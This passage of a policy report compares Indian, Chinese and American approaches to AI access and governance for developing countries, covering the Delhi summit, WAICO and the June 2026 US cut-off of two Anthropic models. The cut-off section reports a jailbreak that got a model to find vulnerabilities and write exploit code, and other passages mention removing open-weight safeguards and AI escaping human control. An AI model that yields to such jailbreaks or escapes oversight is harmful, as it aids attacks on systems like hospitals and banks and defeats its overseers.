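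The committee wanted the existing regulators of finance, telecoms and other industries to regulate how people use AI, rather than the underlying technology. It saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Companies would begin with voluntary measures, and regulators could make some of these compulsory as the industry matured. An AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards.

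The committee noted that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in scientific research and other fields within a decade. It wanted humans to keep final control of AI systems "as far as possible", and it allowed for new laws as risks emerge. But it also wanted India to base its risk assessments on empirical evidence of harm, which is a reasonable standard for deepfakes or discrimination, where investigators can find victims, but a poor one for a danger that governments would have to prevent before it harmed anyone.

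### How the Indian model works

The Indian government is trying to repeat with AI what it did with digital identity and payments. The state provides a cheap common system, known as digital public infrastructure, and agencies and companies build services on it. Aadhaar provides digital identity, UPI handles payments, and DigiLocker holds official documents. Bhashini, the government's language project, lets people use public services by speaking their own language.

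*AI summit is an opportunity. Global South must seize the moment* (2026), an Indian Express editorial, recommends adding AI to systems like these instead of concentrating on expensive proprietary frontier models. At the Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered India's systems as a low-cost model for other developing countries, according to the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times. The model would cost Chad more than it costs India, because most people in Chad are offline and the country would have to build internet connections first.

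India provides shared computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). The budget allocates 44% to computing and 19% to models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Private companies bid to supply the chips, and start-ups and researchers rent them at a subsidised rate of about ₹65 an hour (less than one US dollar).

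The pool has outgrown the 18,000 processors that Brookings reported. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that it had 38,231, according to IANS (2026), and by June it had more than 45,000, according to Financial Express. An opinion article in Deccan Herald that month gave 58,000, but it also called growth from 58,000 to 100,000 a tripling, so the 45,000 figure is safer. SpaceXAI is the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI covers. Even if all 45,000 chips were as powerful as an Nvidia H100, the pool would have about 7% of the computing power that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

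By July the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A pool of 45,000 chips could supply that in about nine days. The total may leave out some large allocations, but it suggests Indian projects are using only part of the pool. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the suppliers would probably sell capacity to foreign customers.

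By February 2026, the government had received more than 500 proposals for Indian models and selected 12 developers, according to PIB. By July it had identified 20 models to support: 12 large language models and 8 small ones. The start-up Sarvam AI has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani.AI has a speech-to-speech model, and BharatGen, a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, makes multilingual models.

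EKA-1, a later model from the Bengaluru company Socket AI, has 26 billion parameters and supports more than 100 languages. Its developers trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took at most about 1.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly an eighth of the level at which the EU imposes extra duties.

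These models could be useful to a bank or ministry that wants to run AI offline on its own machines, but they are much less capable than frontier models. They also depend on foreign hardware. ZenteiQ used Google's chips to train the two small models that the government unveiled with EKA-1. Officials acknowledge on the government's Digital India site that advanced processors are "primarily manufactured in one country". The Deccan Herald article, by a director at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, treats independence from foreign frontier models as unrealistic for now. It recommends that India build enough at home to be able to choose whether to rely on them.

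### What 90 states endorsed in Delhi

India was the first developing country to host one of the AI summits. Published counts of the signatories to the summit's declaration differ because governments kept joining. It had 88 signatories, including countries and organisations, on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

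India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China and Russia endorsed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration.

The table sorts the 90 states by UN regional group and compares them with the members of the seven initiatives that the UN advisory body counted.

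| UN regional group | Member states | In at least one of the seven initiatives, by mid-2024 | Endorsed the Delhi declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 22 | 16 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| All | 193 | 75 | 90 |

In the first three regions, 49 of 141 states endorsed the Delhi declaration, about twice as many as belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. At least 25 of the UN body's 118 countries must therefore have endorsed it, so adding the declaration to the sample would cut the count to 93 or fewer. But the other 92 states did not sign, including Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan, Argentina and Vietnam. The African Union did not sign either, although its Commission had supported the Paris statement.

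On 10 February, officials sent EU governments a draft already labelled "revised" (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). It is almost identical to the final text, so governments had largely settled the wording before the summit opened. The list of signatories does not show whether Gambia or Bhutan had more influence over the Delhi declaration than Kenya had over the Bletchley one.

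The signatories "recognize the importance" of making AI resources affordable enough for all countries to develop and use AI. They favour removing barriers to computing power for research, and they mention open-source AI "where appropriate". The text contains no targets, funding commitments or provisions for technology transfer, and it does not mention that most of the world's computing power is in two countries.

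All the practical initiatives are voluntary, a word that appears ten times in the declaration. They include:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, to promote access to basic AI resources
- the Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice
- a network of scientific institutions that would pool research capabilities
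- guidance on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI

In most cases the governments only "take note" of these initiatives, which in diplomatic language stops short of endorsing them.

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley, many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm.

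Indian and foreign AI companies separately promised, also voluntarily, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Better testing could also improve safety, since models are less safe in those languages. The South Centre says the companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process.

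The South Centre's brief, written by two people, one of whom works in New Delhi, is very favourable to the summit. It argues that the summit put the needs of developing countries at the centre of the AI agenda, and cites the participation of more than half a million people and of delegations from over a hundred countries and organisations.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a more critical view from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Brakel said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that the official outcome included none of this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and hoped these commitments would lead to binding agreements.

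Brakel is right about the text. The South Centre has a good case on attendance and the subjects discussed, but the access it wants for developing countries got no firmer commitment than safety did. The vague wording may have been needed to win American support. Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech in Delhi.

### India's experience of nuclear restrictions

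India's suspicion of restrictions on technology is much older than its AI policy. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict trade in nuclear technology. Other export-control groups followed, and for decades India had trouble buying equipment with possible military uses. The Deccan Herald article argues that each refusal pushed India to develop its own technology.

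India had already refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. Indian governments called this discriminatory because a country that had not tested a weapon by the cutoff date could never qualify. The five states promised to pursue disarmament, but without a deadline.

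In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected to a system in which five states kept nuclear weapons as a source of power and told everyone else to give them up. His objection was to unequal rules, so he could consistently have accepted disarmament that applied to all.

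India's later conduct supports this reading. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restrictions on nuclear trade. India then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. Members of these groups agree to control their exports, including exports to other developing countries. Although India had still not been able to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it was now taking part in the kind of control that had once restricted it.

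The Chemical Weapons Convention is another useful comparison. India joined the convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member and provides for inspections. In a March 2026 statement that was partly about AI, Indian diplomats told the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, that "non-discriminatory implementation" of the convention's provisions on peaceful technology remained essential (*Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW*, 2026).

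So India appears to object more to being excluded than to the controls themselves. It may have joined the export-control groups mainly for status and easier trade, but that would still mean it accepts controls when it values membership enough.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about self-reliance. India built a bomb under restrictions, but advanced chips depend on a few foreign companies and on factories that would take many years to copy. The American cut-off of June 2026 gave Indian advocates of self-reliance a new example to cite, but the chips remain as hard to produce as before.

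### India's claim to lead

Premium Times reported that Africa was "nearly absent" from the Delhi summit while others announced billions of dollars. Africans did attend, including Nigerian exhibitors who showed Dubawa AI, which transcribes speech and accounts for local languages and tones. But most of the investment went to India. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had committed a combined $68 billion there through 2030, and the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged a combined $210 billion.

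These sums are promises, and the conglomerates would spend their money over seven years or more. According to Nolan, India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. If Reliance and Adani spent at an even rate, they would provide only a little over $50 billion of that. Reliance's $110 billion alone is still nearly twice the AI fund that African states announced in Kigali. It is reasonable for India to attract investors, but it competes with other developing countries for foreign data centres, and it can use a summit to promote itself to investors.

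India also moved closer to the United States that week by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that is meant to counter Chinese AI efforts. The alliance includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Kratsios told the summit that countries could have sovereign AI by building on American technology, and India's mix of local models and imported chips is close to that in practice. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told Premium Times that India was the country most confidently rejecting a two-way race between the United States and China. That description is hard to reconcile with India's decision to join one side's supply-chain alliance.

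India stayed out of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI governance body, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes it as a counterweight to Pax Silica. The other four earliest BRICS members, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, all joined. Before Modi visited China in 2025, Indian officials were open to talks about the new body but not to membership, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*.

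*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, warns that staying out of WAICO could isolate India. That seems overstated, because governments can work with both sides. Seventeen of WAICO's 29 founders, including China, had endorsed the Delhi declaration five months earlier.

India agrees with most developing countries about affordable computing, local languages and skills, but differs more from them on the terms for sharing technology. The Group of 77 has asked for technology transfer on concessional terms, while the 2023 declaration protects intellectual property and the 2026 one leaves technology transfer out. India had to find wording that American and European governments would accept, so the declarations may understate what it wants, but they do show what it was willing to give up for a broad agreement.

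The African Union also wants more regulation than India does, and it wants independent national bodies to enforce it. India can rely on existing regulators because its central bank and its telecoms and securities regulators already have staff and legal powers. Light regulation is riskier for a country whose regulators are weak.

The Group of 77 has a better claim than India to speak for developing countries, because its members authorise someone to deliver a common statement. India has no such mandate, but it has more influence than most of the group's members, and it has used that influence to put access and languages at the centre of a summit that the United States and China both endorsed.

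Other developing countries would find it harder to repeat what India did on export controls. India negotiated its way into groups that had once restricted it, partly because the United States wanted access to its market and its help in balancing China. Zambia or Bolivia could not expect the same treatment, so they have more reason than India to want equal rules from the start.

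## What does China offer developing countries, and what have they received?

China offers developing countries training, help with infrastructure, free downloadable AI models, and membership of an international organisation in Shanghai. The models are available, and many people use them. Most of the rest is either still promised or documented only in figures from the Chinese government and its media.

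### From a speech to an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for a greater voice for developing countries and for AI that always remains under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China the day before the announcement.

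China then took these ideas to the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building, without a vote. China drafted it, more than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution encourages richer states to help poorer ones with AI, but it covers only civilian uses and sets no funding amount or deadline, so co-sponsors took on no specific obligations. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Chinese diplomats can cite against export controls.

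In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a capacity-building action plan at the UN and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which has attracted around 100 states.

At China's annual AI conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body for global AI cooperation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also unveiled a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join the body, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement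 founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### How WAICO is meant to work

WAICO is an independent organisation of governments headquartered in Shanghai. It is not part of the UN, but its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its official aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

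The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds joint research and teaching, the coordination of national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Neither list includes a power to restrict what a company trains or sells.

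Joining seems easy. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, five of them at a single meeting with China's assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The eight range from Iran to Dominica, so there is no obvious political or technical test for membership.

China calls every signatory of the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization a founding member, but a state usually becomes legally bound by a treaty only when it ratifies or accepts it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that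 month, according to Vesti.ru's *Agreement Accepted on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

It is less clear when the agreement enters into force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it. The date probably applies only to the decree, because Russian government decrees often take effect about a week after publication. If so, WAICO had two known approvals out of 38 in late November and no confirmed starting date.

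Published summaries of the agreement do not cover how members will vote or who will pay. SESEC, which follows Chinese technical standards for European standards bodies, reported after the signing that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

Two development banks based in China show how much WAICO's voting rules could matter. The five founders of the New Development Bank, in Shanghai, hold equal shares of the votes. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in Beijing, votes depend mainly on each member's share of the capital, and China has about 26% of them, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. If each WAICO member had one vote, African states would have about a third of the total. If votes depended on contributions, China would probably dominate. Even under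 equal voting, China could have a lot of influence if it paid most of the staff.

### Who signed and who stayed away

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the original signatories. The site is an entertainment outlet and an unusual source for a treaty, but its list matches the Reuters count of 10 African and 12 Asian states. The table combines this list with the eight later signatories.

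| UN regional group | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 of 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 of 54 |
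| Latin American and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 of 33 |
| Eastern European | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 of 23 |
| Western European and Others | None | None | 0 of 29 |

These add up to 37, so one more state must have signed by November.

Only two of the 29 founders, Ethiopia and Mozambique, were among the roughly two dozen countries that the World Bank classified as low-income in July 2024. Two other low-income countries, Sudan and Togo, have since joined. Of the remaining founders, 14 were lower-middle-income, 10 were upper-middle-income, and two, Oman and Russia, were high-income. The Bank did not classify Venezuela. These counts assume that "Congo" means the Republic of the Congo, as it does at the UN.

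WAICO has nevertheless attracted many states that earlier initiatives did not include. Judging by well-known memberships, only eight of its 29 founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa) belonged to any of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's sample. The other 21 were probably among the 118 states that belonged to none. Of the later signatories, probably only Georgia had taken part in one. Adding WAICO, with its 37 known signatories, to the sample would therefore reduce the number of states outside every initiative from 118 to about 90.

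No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original signatories, according to *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times. India stayed out, and Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list either, although all four belong to BRICS with China. Nigeria, Rwanda, Mexico and Chile are also absent.

Far more governments supported China's resolution and its Group of Friends than signed its treaty. Some of those that haven't signed may need more time, others may want to see the voting rules first, and a few probably don't want to annoy Washington. The list of signatories cannot show which reason matters most.

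### What Guterres's presence meant

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The description is very favorable to China, but the quotation comes from China's state news agency.

The UN secretary-general's attendance gave WAICO some prestige and suggested that he did not see it as a threat to the UN's work. But WAICO is not a UN agency, and a secretary-general cannot endorse a treaty on behalf of 193 governments. Xinhua also quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO has 38 signatories, so for now the UN's own Global Dialogue comes much closer to giving every nation a seat.

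### Training, centres and computing power

China's most specific new promise is 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to Fudan University's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to provide these places through cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

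That works out at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the Group of 77's 134 members. Eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry in Lesotho but would have little effect in Indonesia. A place could mean anything from a few days of lectures to months of technical work.

| Offer | What China has promised | What has arrived | Independent figures? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
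| Training | Ten programmes by the end of 2025; 5,000 places over the following years | Workshops with participants from about 40 states | No count of graduates; the 5,000 is a Chinese government figure |
| Cooperation centres | Centres with four regional or political groupings | A BRICS centre, which Xi announced in 2024 | None on what the centres have achieved |
| Computing power | Help with infrastructure, without an amount | Commercial services from Chinese cloud companies | Some on cloud sites, none on donated computing |
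| Models | Open-weight models and help using them | Models that anyone can download | Yes, though the estimates are rough |
| A seat | Membership of WAICO | 38 signatures and two known approvals | Reuters for the first 29 signatures |

Computing power is the weakest part of China's offer, mainly because Chinese companies are themselves short of advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most would go to customers in China. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective. Even so, SpaceXAI alone was using the equivalent of about three times that many Nvidia H100s at the end of the year, and Huawei's chips were generally less powerful than H100s.

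Malaysia's experience shows that politics can also hinder the use of Chinese technology. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on thousands of Huawei processors. Her office retracted the remarks about Huawei a day later without explanation. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement the following year, so it evidently considered membership less risky.

### Open-weight models as access

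Open-weight models are China's most useful contribution so far. A university in Nairobi can download a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, train it further on Swahili documents and run it on a local server. This requires neither a Chinese government programme nor WAICO membership. Singapore's national AI programme based a 2025 version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that these models let developing countries cheaply bypass decades of weak digital infrastructure, and that cutting-edge technology is of little use to them while it stays in a laboratory. For many everyday uses, such as translation or answering farmers' questions, this is a good argument. The newspaper gives no figures for how many people in developing countries use the models.

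The best available figures on DeepSeek's use come from Microsoft, an American competitor. In January 2026 it estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's share of AI use at about half in Belarus and Cuba, where American services are hard to get. It estimated the share at a little over a tenth in countries such as Ethiopia and Uganda, so most African users were still choosing other services.

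Those estimates also include DeepSeek's chatbot, which sends users' text to servers in China and which the company can withdraw, much as an American company can withdraw its own. Only people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware, or on a server rented from a host they trust, have a copy that nobody can take away.

Access to future models is also less secure than access to existing ones. Chinese companies release open-weight models partly because doing so wins them users, and they could stop once they no longer need to. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. A country with an older Qwen model could keep using it, but it would gradually fall behind newer models.

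In September 2026, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi promised that China would help set up a BRICS open-source community for AI. According to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, he also offered cooperation on large language models, training courses, and help building smart factories. A shared community could give users in Ethiopia or Brazil better documentation and more influence over which languages the models support. However, it would add little if it only redistributed models already free to download.

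### Motives and objections

Developing countries had their own reasons to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), even without Chinese pressure. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Uzbekistan's government expects membership to bring technology partnerships, foreign expertise and "state-of-the-art technologies", according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Group of 77 has been requesting much the same things at the UN since 2023.

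Some also like China's order of priorities. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia: "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." He wanted countries to have a chance to take part in the AI economy first. Mongolia is not among the 37 known signatories.

Support at the UN is an obvious benefit for China, since WAICO's 38 members make up a fifth of the General Assembly, but they do not vote as a bloc. The Republic of the Congo led the move to block Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future. Five other future signatories, including Russia, voted against that move, and China abstained. Joining WAICO also does not require Brazil or Kenya to follow China on AI resolutions.

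Chinese companies also stand to gain customers. If WAICO's members adopt technical standards that Chinese products already meet, those companies will find it easier to win contracts there. The state news agency Xinhua puts China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. Shared standards could also save a small country the cost of writing its own. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority, and standards are the most likely way for it to do so.

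American chip controls give China another reason to look for partners. In Shanghai, Xi warned against overstretching the idea of national security, which The Business Times interpreted as a rebuttal of American policy. The controls make it difficult for China to export computing power but do not stop it from giving away models. Every country that builds services on Chinese models has some reason to oppose measures that would weaken Chinese developers.

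China officially responds to questions about its motives by saying that somebody has to act. Economic Daily's *In Global AI Governance, Action Is What Counts* (2026) argues that governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology, and badly under-represents developing countries. The newspaper is state-owned, but the UN advisory body said much the same in 2024.

Critics also warn that developing countries could swap dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. For most, a second supplier is an improvement, because they can use each supplier's offer to bargain with the other. The risk of dependence is greater when a government buys its chips, cloud service, model and training from the same country, since replacing one part may mean replacing the rest. Contracts that let a ministry move its data and run other models would reduce that risk at little cost.

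Surveillance is a more serious objection, because a system may harm people other than the government that buys it. In 2019 Steven Feldstein, a researcher on digital repression, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. The same year the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

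The usual Chinese reply is that each country should decide for itself how to use technology, and Xi's 2023 initiative likewise emphasises respect for national sovereignty. Respect for sovereignty protects a government from foreign interference, but it does nothing for an opposition politician whose own government is reading her messages. She would have to rely on national courts and data-protection bodies, and the African Union's proposals for independent regulators would help her more than any of WAICO's published functions.

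### China's double position

China speaks for countries that were left out of AI governance, though it was seldom left out itself. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Velasco and colleagues included it in their proposed group of leading AI states. It shares one complaint with poorer states, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. But it still ranks second only to the United States in AI computing power and in the number of notable models it releases.

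A limit on training the most powerful models would therefore apply directly to companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, but it would not restrict developers in Lesotho or Laos today, because none of them are close to any likely threshold. China and most of WAICO's other members share an interest in cheaper chips and open models, but only China would have to stop or slow its own frontier projects.

China might still agree, because a government that wants close control over AI has its own reasons to fear a system nobody can control. According to Chatham House, China wants AI to stay under human control and resists the idea of models training themselves until a superintelligent system escapes that control. Chatham House adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

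The terms of any agreement to slow AI development would matter a great deal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down, but also wanted Washington to further restrict China's access to chips. According to The Irish Times, he argued that any global decision on pace should protect "the lead of the US and its allies". An agreement on those terms would confirm what China has been telling developing countries since 2023. China could more easily accept a fixed ceiling that applied equally to it and the United States, since it would have room to catch up.

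Open-weight models could set China against its partners. Users can remove these models' safeguards, so a serious restriction on dangerous AI would probably limit the release of the most capable weights. WAICO's other members would then lose access to later versions of these models, the most useful thing China has given them. China might agree to such a restriction in return for American concessions on chips, possibly in its new AI talks with Washington, in which none of those members takes part.

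## What did the American cut-off of June 2026 teach other countries?

The cut-off taught other countries that the US government can cut off their access to a frontier model overnight, without consulting them, and that allies get no special protection. It lasted less than three weeks and affected two models, one of which had been public for three days. Governments said little about it officially, but founders, journalists and researchers in India, South Africa and Brazil saw it as proof that their countries depend too much on American AI.

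### The cut-off and the return of access

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for a broad release, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to improve their defences. Financial Express reported that some Indian companies and government agencies got early access in the first days of June.

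On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to about 50 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

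Three days later, on a Friday evening, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

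Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the order and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners, and did not say when the Indian bodies would get the model back.

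Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

### The security case

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Deccan Herald attributed the jailbreak to a Chinese group, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

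There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself ranks above those of nearly all human experts. Anthropic also expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities. A government that waited for proof of harm might not act until after an attack on a hospital or a bank, which would do much more harm than a short suspension. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

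Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak added little danger. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did not keep that capability from anyone. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique, not others that attackers might find later. The government gave its reasons in private letters, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two accounts.

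The order led to one safety improvement. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless coding requests.

### Why people abroad saw it as denial

The order restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 but a French hospital could not. In the Brazilian legal critique *A nacionalidade como critério de exclusão de acesso*, Medina (2026) objects that the test should have been a person's conduct or individual risk. If the jailbreak was dangerous in anyone's hands, the obvious safety measure was to withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic did withdraw it from everyone, but only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

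The government may have chosen this test mainly because it was using export controls, which work by licensing transfers to foreigners. The United States apparently had no law designed for recalling an unsafe model.

The procedure also made the safety reason harder to believe. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. The State Department, which would have to deal with complaints from foreign governments, therefore had no guaranteed say. An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued that without clear standards, it is hard to tell legitimate safety precautions from industrial policy and geopolitics.

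Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Correio Braziliense's *IA como arma de Estado* (2026), a Brazilian opinion article, described the order as partly political retaliation. That is possible, but the government was cautious about OpenAI too, and later in June got it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

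Nobody outside Anthropic had access to Fable 5 during the cut-off, but some critics got this important fact wrong. Correio Braziliense claimed that American users still had the models, and a South African commentator wrote that American developers kept "unrestricted access". The mistake was understandable, because the order itself applied only to foreigners.

### India

India had more at stake than most countries. It was the second-largest market for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with 5.8% of Claude.ai use. A week before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, had announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences.

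The loss of Mythos 5 worried security companies more than the loss of Fable 5. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Pankit Desai, head of the security firm Sequretek, said that Fable's absence would hardly matter but that losing Mythos was a setback. Another executive warned that the time needed to fix vulnerabilities would go from hours back to weeks. Indian companies were still designing their systems around these models, so he was describing faster fixes that they had hoped to gain.

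The Deccan Herald article compared the cut-off with the technology restrictions India faced after its 1974 nuclear test. The comparison is loose, since those restrictions were a response to the test, while the 2026 order applied to every foreign country.

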